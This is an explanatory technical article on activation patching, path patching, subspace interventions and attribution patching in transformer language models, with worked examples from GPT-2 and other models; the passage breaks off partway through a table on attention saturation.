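# How transformer architecture affects activation patching and causal intervention

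## Transformers, activation patching and what a patch needs

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves one of its internal values, and inserts that value while the same network processes a different input. If the output shifts, the value carried something that distinguishes the two inputs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use it mostly on language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of these are transformers, a family of networks that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers differ in how they normalise, share, cap and route their internal values, and these differences affect whether an experimenter can swap one value cleanly and what the result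 means.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers used for much of the early work, that vector has 768 entries. Older models add a second vector for the token's position. Newer ones usually encode position later, in the attention computation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

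From there each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that passes up through the layers. Each layer has two halves, attention and an MLP, and each half computes something from the stream and adds the result back. If $x^l$ is the stream before layer $l$, then

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x^l) + \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(x^l + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x^l)\big).$$

Unrolling this over all the layers shows that the final stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers wrote. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

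Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. From the stream at each position a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at this position and all earlier ones, and converts those scores into weights that sum to one, the attention pattern. Then it averages the values with those weights, multiplies by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position:

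$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = (A\,V)\,W_O .$$

(A mask, omitted here, blocks later positions.) Queries and keys therefore determine where a head copies from, and values determine what it copies. Software usually computes all the heads of a layer in one matrix multiplication, which makes them look like a single unit. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately, with its own slice of the output matrix, and adding the results, so each head has its own term in the sum.

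The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. The entries of the intermediate vector are its neurons. Before each half of a layer uses the stream, and again after the last layer, a normalisation layer rescales the vector by a number it computes from that vector.

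At the last position, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the probability of each possible next token.

An activation is any value the network computes for a particular input, from a single neuron's output to the whole residual stream at one position. The weights are the matrices learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. Patching changes activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

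### Three runs

The procedure needs two matched prompts. The clean prompt shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt differs in the one detail that matters. In an example that Zhang and Nanda (2023) use in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted one "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter then makes three runs:

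1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the software saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place the software overwrites the activation with the saved clean one. Everything after that place then runs as normal.

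If the model outputs "Paris" again in the patched run, the chosen activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. A sweep repeats the patched run for every component of interest.

Activation patching came from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this analysis to language models to study gender bias. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that", set one neuron to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse", and measured the change in the odds of "he" against "she". They ran a similar test on attention heads with longer sentences, changing "she" to "he" and comparing two possible continuations. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*,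 set up a clean run, a corrupted run, and a corrupted run with one clean state restored. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, and measured the probability of the right answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied such interventions to single heads on a task about names that has since become the field's standard exercise. Their main measure was the logit difference.

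### A worked example with names

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" corrupts the sentence and makes "John" the natural next word. The measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in all three runs.

Suppose the clean run gives +3 and the corrupted run −3. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt again, overwrites the output of one attention head with that head's output from the clean run, and gets a logit difference of 0. The share of the effect that the patch recovered is

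$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. A negative score means it pushed the model further towards "John".

Measured values are close to these. Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this type, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for such experiments, uses eight prompts in four mirrored pairs and reports +3.55 clean and −3.55 corrupted. The two values are symmetric because the corrupted set contains the same eight prompts with the members of each pair swapped. Single prompts in the set vary from 1.72 to 5.77,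 which is a good reason to average over many.

The tutorial then patches the residual stream at the start of each of the 12 layers and at each of 15 positions, 180 places in all. Up to layer 7, nearly all the effect is at the second mention of a name, the only word that differs between the prompts. During layers 7 and 8, it moves to the final token. Nanda, who wrote the library, points out in *Attribution Patching* that the start and end points were certain beforehand, because only the changed word differs at the input and the model's answer is read from the final token at the output. The experiment shows that the information moves between these positions within two layers, without passing through other tokens.

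A score of one half can mean two things. The head may carry part of the information about which name to choose, or the patch may have damaged the computation so that all names are about equally likely, which also gives a logit difference of 0 and a "recovery" of 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this and recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately. If the logit for "John" fell and the logit for "Mary" did not rise, the patch may only have done damage. It also helps to use a corrupted prompt with an unrelated third name in place of the second "John". This prompt favours neither Mary nor John, so its logit difference starts near zero and damage alone no longer looks like recovery.

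### Why the logit difference

The obvious alternative to the logit difference is the probability of the right answer, which Meng and colleagues used. That probability depends both on whether a name comes next and on which name it is, and the experimenter wants to separate the two. In one of the tutorial's test sentences, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%. "John" gets 15.35 and 4.5%, and "the" gets a logit of 15.38, slightly above "John". A component that favours names in general raises the probability of "Mary" without helping the model choose between Mary and John. Its effect cancels in the logit difference, as does any constant that the model adds to every logit, though such a constant doesn't change the probabilities either.

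Probability is also exponential in the logits, while each component of the network adds a vector to the residual stream, which, apart from the final normalisation, amounts to adding a number to the logit difference. Direct logit attribution reads off these numbers component by component. Suppose only two names are possible. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of "Mary" from 27% to 73% if the difference was −1 before, but only from 95% to 99% if it was +3. Heimersheim and Nanda put the change in probability from a contribution of that size at anywhere from 1 to 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

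The choice of metric affects which heads a sweep finds. GPT-2 small has two heads that work strongly against the right name. Zhang and Nanda patched every head in turn, corrupting the prompts by swapping names, and detected both of these heads with logit difference but only one with probability. A likely reason is that the right name's probability is already close to zero in the corrupted run, so a head that lowers it further can hardly change it.

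The logit difference ignores every token except the chosen ones. When that is a concern, researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved. The logit difference also needs a task with a definite right and wrong token. *Weight Patching* (2026), which studies instruction following, argues that scoring single tokens is often too narrow for behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since each adds almost no compute once the run is done, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

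### Copying clean values in, or corrupted values

The three runs above put a clean value into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, putting a corrupted value into the clean run, is called noising. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour can survive without it. The two tests are not symmetric, because the rest of the network is in a different state in each.

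Suppose that two components, A and B, feed a third, and that the behaviour needs both. Patching the clean value of A into the corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but patching the corrupted value of A into the clean run breaks it. If either component alone is enough, patching the clean value of A into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, while patching the corrupted value of A into the clean run does no harm, because B is still clean.

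| How A and B combine | Clean value into corrupted run (denoising) | Corrupted value into clean run (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | No effect from A or B alone; misses both | Either one breaks the behaviour; finds both |
| Either enough (OR) | Either one restores the behaviour; finds both | No effect from A or B alone; misses both |
| Contributions add up (ADDER) | Each restores a part; finds both | Each removes a part; finds both |

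The third row comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which proves the pattern for circuits, small sets of components and connections that carry out a behaviour. The paper notes that most automated circuit searches rely on noising and so tend to leave out redundant parts. It proposes running both a noising and a denoising search and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two searches are equally strict, because if one keeps more connections, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong class.

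Depth adds another difference between noising and denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron restores the answer because its clean value already includes the effects of everything below it, but restoring only the head leaves the embedding of "Peace" corrupted. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies one point that the information passes through and can miss necessary components earlier in the model.

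### Zeros, averages and noise

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with a matched alternative. The crudest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across the set, such as the particular name a head copies, and preserves what stays constant, such as the fact that it copies a name at all. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, and averaged only within the same sentence template to keep the grammar intact. Resample ablation substitutes the component's value on one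 other input, which is the same operation as noising.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between matched prompts to ablation in most situations because matched prompts control what changes. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that depend on which person is named. Components that only encode that the answer is a country behave the same in both runs, so patching them has no effect. Zeroing components would disrupt both functions.

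Experimenters can also corrupt a prompt with random noise, which doesn't require writing a second prompt. Meng and colleagues added noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping names and subjects. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swaps did. In the names task, noise made one early head of GPT-2 small appear to harm performance, although that head helps on clean prompts by flagging the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swaps gave the sharper peaks.

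### Four conditions

Whichever variant the experimenter picks, a patch needs four things before its result means much, and the model's architecture bears on all of them.

Activation patching can isolate a component only if that component has its own activation to swap. In GPT-2, each head and each MLP adds its own vector to the residual stream. An experimenter can replace the whole stream at one position, one layer's output, or a single head or neuron, and can also patch only a head's values or only its attention pattern. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the effects of these last two patches add up to roughly the effect of patching the head's whole output. They show that the important heads in layers 7 and 8 matter because of what they copy, while the earlier and later ones matter because of where they copy from. But when several heads share one key, swapping that key changes all of them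 at once.

The swapped value must keep its meaning in the other run. At a minimum, the fifth token of one prompt has to play the same role as the fifth token of the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) discards every pair whose token counts differ. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) instead copies position by position up to the length of the shorter prompt, which keeps more data but can put one word's value in another word's place if the prompts are misaligned. Even with aligned prompts, a run with one clean head among corrupted ones is a mixture that no actual prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that patched states often lie outside the model's natural range across a wide variety of methods, and mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Some of this divergence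 is harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies the dangerous case, in which the patched model gives the expected output by a route that the unpatched model does not use, so the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that is not there. The paper builds cases where the truth is known and uses them to score methods for detecting the problem.

The rest of the network must not hide a patch's effect. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name only when the usual heads are disabled. Disabling one of the usual heads therefore lowers the output by less than that head was contributing, because backup heads in later layers make up part of the loss. A small measured effect may then reflect the later layers more than the component being tested.

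Finally, the sweep over components must be computationally feasible. Each patch requires a forward pass, so computation grows in proportion to the number of places tested. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, and testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs for one pair of prompts. Nanda's gradient method estimates all of these effects from three passes, but less accurately. Generating long answers after each patch adds more computation. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* patches three components in every layer for 215 cases and lets the model write up to 4,096 tokens after each patch, which took from a few hours for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to about a day per model on one graphics processor. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* saves computation by patching only every fifth layer and the second-to-last. On the names task in GPT-2 small, patching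 every fifth layer would show that the information had moved to the final token, but not that it moved in layers 7 and 8.

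## Path patching, subspace swaps and the circuits they have found

Patching the output of an attention head changes everything downstream of it. In the names task, a patch to a head in layer 7 of GPT-2 small can affect the answer by changing where a head in layer 9 attends, by passing through an MLP, or by going straight to the logits. The measured effect is the total over all these routes. Path patching restricts the change to one route. Wang and colleagues devised it to trace how the model does the names task, working backwards from the output. *APP* (2025), which tries to reduce the computation path patching requires, describes it as one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits.

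### Patching one route

Path patching requires a sender and a receiver. The sender is the head under test, and the receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. In the names task, the clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names in the same places.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
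2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value. Hold every other attention head at its clean output, but let the model recompute the MLPs and normalisation layers.
3. Record the value that the receiver would take in that run.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time with the recorded value in the receiver. Recompute everything after it and measure the logit difference.

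Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every path to the receiver that passes through another head. Paths through MLPs stay open, so the "direct" effect of one head on another includes any effect that passes through the MLPs between them.

None of this would work if layers did not add their outputs together. Because the stream $x^l$ that a receiver in layer $l$ reads is a sum, step 2 changes only the sender's term $h$ and the terms $m_k$ of the MLPs in between that respond to it:

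$$\tilde{x}^l = x^l + \big(h^{\text{corrupted}} - h^{\text{clean}}\big) + \sum_k \big(\tilde{m}_k - m_k\big).$$

If each layer overwrote the stream, the receiver's input would contain no separate term for the sender, and the experimenter would have nothing to exchange. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, make the same point with a two-layer residual network. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x) + f_0(x) + x$. Giving each occurrence of the input its own label yields

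$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 ,$$

with one copy of the input for each route. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, they feed the corrupted input to $x_3$ and the clean input to the other three. A plain chain, $f_1(f_0(x))$, has only one route and nothing to separate. Each additional block doubles the number of routes, so the 24 half-layers of GPT-2 small give about 17 million even before anyone distinguishes heads or token positions. Experimenters therefore test groups of routes.

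The inputs to $f_1$ add up, but $f_1$ is nonlinear, so the effects of patching two routes separately need not sum to the effect of patching both.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by raising the logit of [B] after "[A][B] … [A]". In this account, a head in an early layer writes each token's identity at the next position, and the induction head uses this to find whatever followed [A] last time. The test model had two attention layers of eight heads and no MLPs. It added position information only to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream, so swapping tokens left the position inputs unchanged. The researchers scored each account from 0%, no better than assuming that the induction heads do not matter, to 100%, the same loss as the full model on every example.

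The standard account scored 28.2%, so it missed most of the effect even in a model of 16 heads. Adding routes through first-layer heads that look mostly at their own position raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing matches over several tokens raised it to 55.2%. Accounting for the tendency of one of the two induction heads to promote tokens merely because they have appeared before brought it to 73.5%. A high score would not prove an account complete. If a majority vote among many identical components determines the answer, any majority of them explains the output, and the method gives no reason to look for the rest.

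### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the names task, which they call indirect object identification, is still the most detailed result from path patching. They studied GPT-2 small, which gives every head its own keys and values and has a learned vector for each absolute position. They started with the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. These "name movers" attend to the right name with an average weight of 0.59 and copy whatever they attend to. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 copy with the opposite sign, and corrupting them raised the logit difference.

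Next, patching paths into the name movers' queries showed that four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered. Corrupting these heads made the name movers attend more to the repeated name, "John". Patching paths into the values of the four heads then identified earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and includes about 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position.

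The four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Patching in their outputs from altered sentences showed that they carry both the identity of that name and the position of its first mention. The logit difference is close to $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of identity. The position signal appears to be relative, since adding text before the sentence changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57.

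The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head was set to its average output. This is weaker support than it looks, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares their logit differences. These were close when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Such gaps can arise because backup heads take over when other heads fail.

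The circuit did predict a failure. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentions Mary again made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John again instead, the rate was 0.4%.

A later reproduction, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), patched the heads of GPT-2 small at the final token and found the same three name movers, in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. Both papers measure a strong negative effect for head 10.7, but the reproduction calls it a "backup head", while Wang and colleagues class it as a negative name mover, though they did find that its contribution turns positive once the name movers are removed.

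Two gaps affect how far the result extends. The circuit consists only of attention heads, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same design, few heads affected the logits directly there too, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

### Facts, multiple choice and counting

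Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same basic design as GPT-2 small. Over about a thousand facts, adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the clean residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring a single MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall the fact when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and they edited facts by changing MLP weights in those layers.

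The conclusion depends partly on the noise, since Zhang and Nanda got much lower peaks in the same model by swapping subjects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat causal tracing as path patching with a noisy second input, and they compared noisy inputs with matched ones on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". GPT-2 continues these with a number 88.1% of the time. Running noisy inputs through head 5.6 of GPT-2 small cut that to 82.5%, while running a different number through the same head left it at 88.0%. The head seems to help the model recognise that a number is present, whichever number it is, so its effect shows up with noise but not with a matched prompt.

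*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites work showing that the place where causal tracing locates a fact may not be where editing it works.

The largest model in this group is Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers of 64 heads. It uses relative positions and simpler normalisation than GPT-2. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the text of the right option to that option's letter. Activation patching and direct logit attribution still worked at this size and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that write the answer. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries, keys and values of these heads to a few dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions,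 and found that those dimensions partly encode an option's place in the list. When they replaced the usual letters with random ones, this account explained only part of what the heads did.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used a simpler task in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* and traced most of its effect to a few heads. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, long strings of B's and C's and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. Zeroing a few heads removed most of the shift, but the number needed depended on the order of the symbols. One head accounted for 90.6% of the effect when the B's came first, while twelve accounted for only 65.5% when the C's did. Removing eight heads chosen on symbol prompts with yes/no answers also cut accuracy on a plain-English task of weighing conflicting reports by 8.2 percentage points,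 against 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

### Swapping part of a state

The Chinchilla result concerns a few dimensions of a head's vectors, and that raises the question of how to patch less than a whole activation. Let $h$ be the state in the run under test, $h'$ the state at the same place in the other run, and $\Delta = h' - h$. Ordinary patching replaces $h$ with $h + \Delta$. A subspace swap moves only the part of the difference that lies in chosen directions, the orthonormal columns of a matrix $P$:

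$$h \;\to\; h + PP^\top \Delta .$$

Much of this literature calls any such swap, partial or whole, an interchange intervention. The experimenter writes down a simple causal model of the task, uses it to predict what the network should output after the swap, and counts how often the network's output matches. Distributed alignment search learns $P$ by gradient descent, so that the patched network gives the predicted answer as reliably as possible.

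Can a search like that find a direction which works when patched but which the network never uses? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that it can. In their toy network the state has three coordinates. The input writes to the first and third, so changing the input from 0 to 1 gives $\Delta = (1,0,1)$. The output reads the second and third with weights $w = (0,2,1)$. The only working route is the third coordinate. The first is disconnected, because nothing reads it, and the second is dormant, because nothing writes to it. Now patch along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which avoids the third coordinate altogether:

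$$(v^\top\Delta)\,v = \big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\big), \qquad w^\top\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\big) = 1 = w^\top \Delta .$$

The patch has exactly the same effect as swapping the entire state. It reads variation from the disconnected coordinate and writes it into the dormant one, which then drives the output.

They found the same pattern in the names task. Swapping one direction in an MLP's output lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping the whole output raised it by 8%. They did not reject subspace patching in general. A direction in the residual stream passed their further checks, and they consider the residual stream less prone to this problem than MLP outputs.

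Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful, and disputed that the pathway is dormant. They would treat well-documented cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion", a phrase Tanyel and Ayvaz quote. The disagreement is about what a patch should establish. The toy direction is a real finding if a patch should show what the network can do when its activations are changed, but a false one if it should show how the network produces its ordinary answer, since ordinary inputs never change the second coordinate.

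Tanyel and Ayvaz turned part of this into a measurement by comparing every learned direction with a swap of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state swap involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computed there. Let $w$ now be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the state. To first order, a swap along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta),$$

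and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. Take $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$. The whole state gives 1, the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ gives 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to that one gives −0.207. The usual training loss rewards any larger effect, so it draws the search towards the halfway direction, whether or not that direction represents anything.

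They trained such directions in 14 models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Swapping the whole of the last state before the output must have the same effect as changing the entire prompt, because nothing else reaches the answer. Swapping only the learned direction had a larger effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where any direction could, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When they changed only the loss, to target the whole-state effect, the learned directions' effects differed from it by a median of 3.0%.

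Results are messier inside the network, because most places carry only part of the effect. In six small models, swapping the learned direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places it changed the output although a whole-state swap had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total, but the gap between the two swaps can be large. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, swapping the whole state at one verb of a movie review moved the answer by about 0.1 of the full effect, while swapping the learned direction moved it by 0.86. The learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 when every later attention pattern was held fixed, so it had worked mainly by making later heads attend to the verb, which the ordinary change of input does not do.

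Whole-state swaps can understate what the network does. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched one or two regions of the sentence at a time, so they would miss an effect spread over three or more. Some of the 4,300 places may therefore carry real information. The results do not settle whether to call the remaining cases illusions, but they do show that a larger effect is poor evidence that a learned direction has isolated the right variable.

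### Different models, different results

The circuits above come from a handful of models, and two studies suggest that similar experiments on other models can give quite different results. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two techniques that use patching to make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads. Researchers choose the heads by patching each one's average output into prompts with scrambled examples and measuring how much this restores the right answer. They then add the vector to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples into one without.

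Da Silva and colleagues ran both on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 word tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the patched model reached a given fraction of its own five-shot accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
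| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Function vectors are based on the assumption that a small number of attention heads carry the task. A few heads were often enough for translation into English. But for country capitals in Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector had no effect until it was built from 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half the heads in the model.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, compared GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B on short logic puzzles whose answers were true, false or unknown. They zeroed the residual stream either at the full stops and question mark or at all other tokens. The punctuation tokens were necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in DeepSeek, and none in Gemma. They also swapped the state at the first full stop between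 two puzzles, then asked about the other puzzle's facts. DeepSeek answered from the swapped-in facts about 20% of the time at most layers and about 60% at layer 4, while the swap had little effect on Gemma.

Finally, they replaced one layer's activations with those of another layer in the same model. The middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma were hard to replace, while DeepSeek's layers became more interchangeable on prompts that contained reasoning rules. Layers were less replaceable when the rule was an "if … then" statement than when it was an "all … are" statement.

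Neither study can show that architecture caused these differences. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a pattern across the number of layers, heads and key-value heads, width, vocabulary, attention type, activation function and context length, and found none. Gemma 2 9B stood out, with a top token probability near 1 even in its early layers, but its developers also trained it by distillation, that is, to imitate another model. The model families all differed in data and optimisation as well as design. Training also made a difference between models of the same design. On average, function vectors worked better in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, while task vectors worked worse.

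Chauhan and colleagues compared three models but trained them differently. They fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights on the puzzles and used small low-rank updates for DeepSeek and Gemma, which confounds training method with architecture. They suggest context length, normalisation and distillation among the possible causes of the differences between models, and describe their interpretations as speculative. Their table of architectures also lists GPT-2 as normalising after each sublayer, when it normalises before, so the table is a poor basis for inferences about normalisation.

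To attribute a difference to one design feature, researchers must either compare two models trained alike except for that feature or intervene on the feature inside a single model. Da Silva and colleagues leave controlled training comparisons to groups with more resources.

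## Attribution patching and the sources of its error

Each patch needs its own forward pass, so testing every head at every position of a 50-token prompt takes 32 × 32 × 50 = 51,200 runs in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. Models have far more neurons than heads. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

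Attribution patching, Nanda's gradient method, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For heads in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, he estimates that it reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000. He recommends using the method to find candidates and then checking them with activation patching.

### Gradient times change

Let $a$ be an activation in the run under test, and let $a+\delta$ be its value in the other run. Write $M(a)$ for the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of that one activation. A real patch measures

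$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

Attribution patching replaces $M$ with a straight line that has the same slope at $a$:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

The two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply $\delta$ for every activation. A single backward pass supplies the gradient for every activation, because backpropagation computes all the gradients as it works back from the output to the input. After that, each estimate takes only a multiplication and a sum.

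Linear estimates also add up within a layer. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum of its estimates at each position. Estimates from different layers don't add up this way, since a head in layer 8 may depend on a head in layer 7.

The error is whatever the straight line misses. Taylor's theorem splits it into two parts:

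$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac16 L_3 \|\delta\|^3 .$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation, and describes how $M$ curves. $L_3$ bounds how fast that curvature changes between $a$ and $a+\delta$. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the estimate but quadruples the second-order term, so the estimate tends to be less reliable for large changes. This fits Nanda's experience that attribution patching works decently for a head's output and badly for a whole residual stream.

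Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, added vectors of increasing length to the residual stream of GPT-2-style models and compared the gradient's prediction with the measured logit difference. At the last token after layer 7, the deviation from a straight line stayed mostly below 20% within a limited range of lengths and grew beyond it. Other sites ranged from a good fit to strong nonlinearity. The experiment used preset lengths, but in a real patch the second prompt determines the size of the change, which may fall outside the linear range.

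### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for components that matter but that attribution patching ranks low. They found two main causes of these errors, one of which is the softmax in attention.

Suppose that a patch changes one key, and therefore one token's attention score. The weight on that token is then $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the amount by which its score exceeds the combined score of all the other tokens. This curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The gradient estimate is the slope at the starting point times the change in $s$:

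| Start of $s$ | End of $s$ | True change in attention weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | −0.880 | −0.003 |
| −2 | 8 | +0.880 | +1.05 |
| 0 | 8 | +0.500 | +2.00 |

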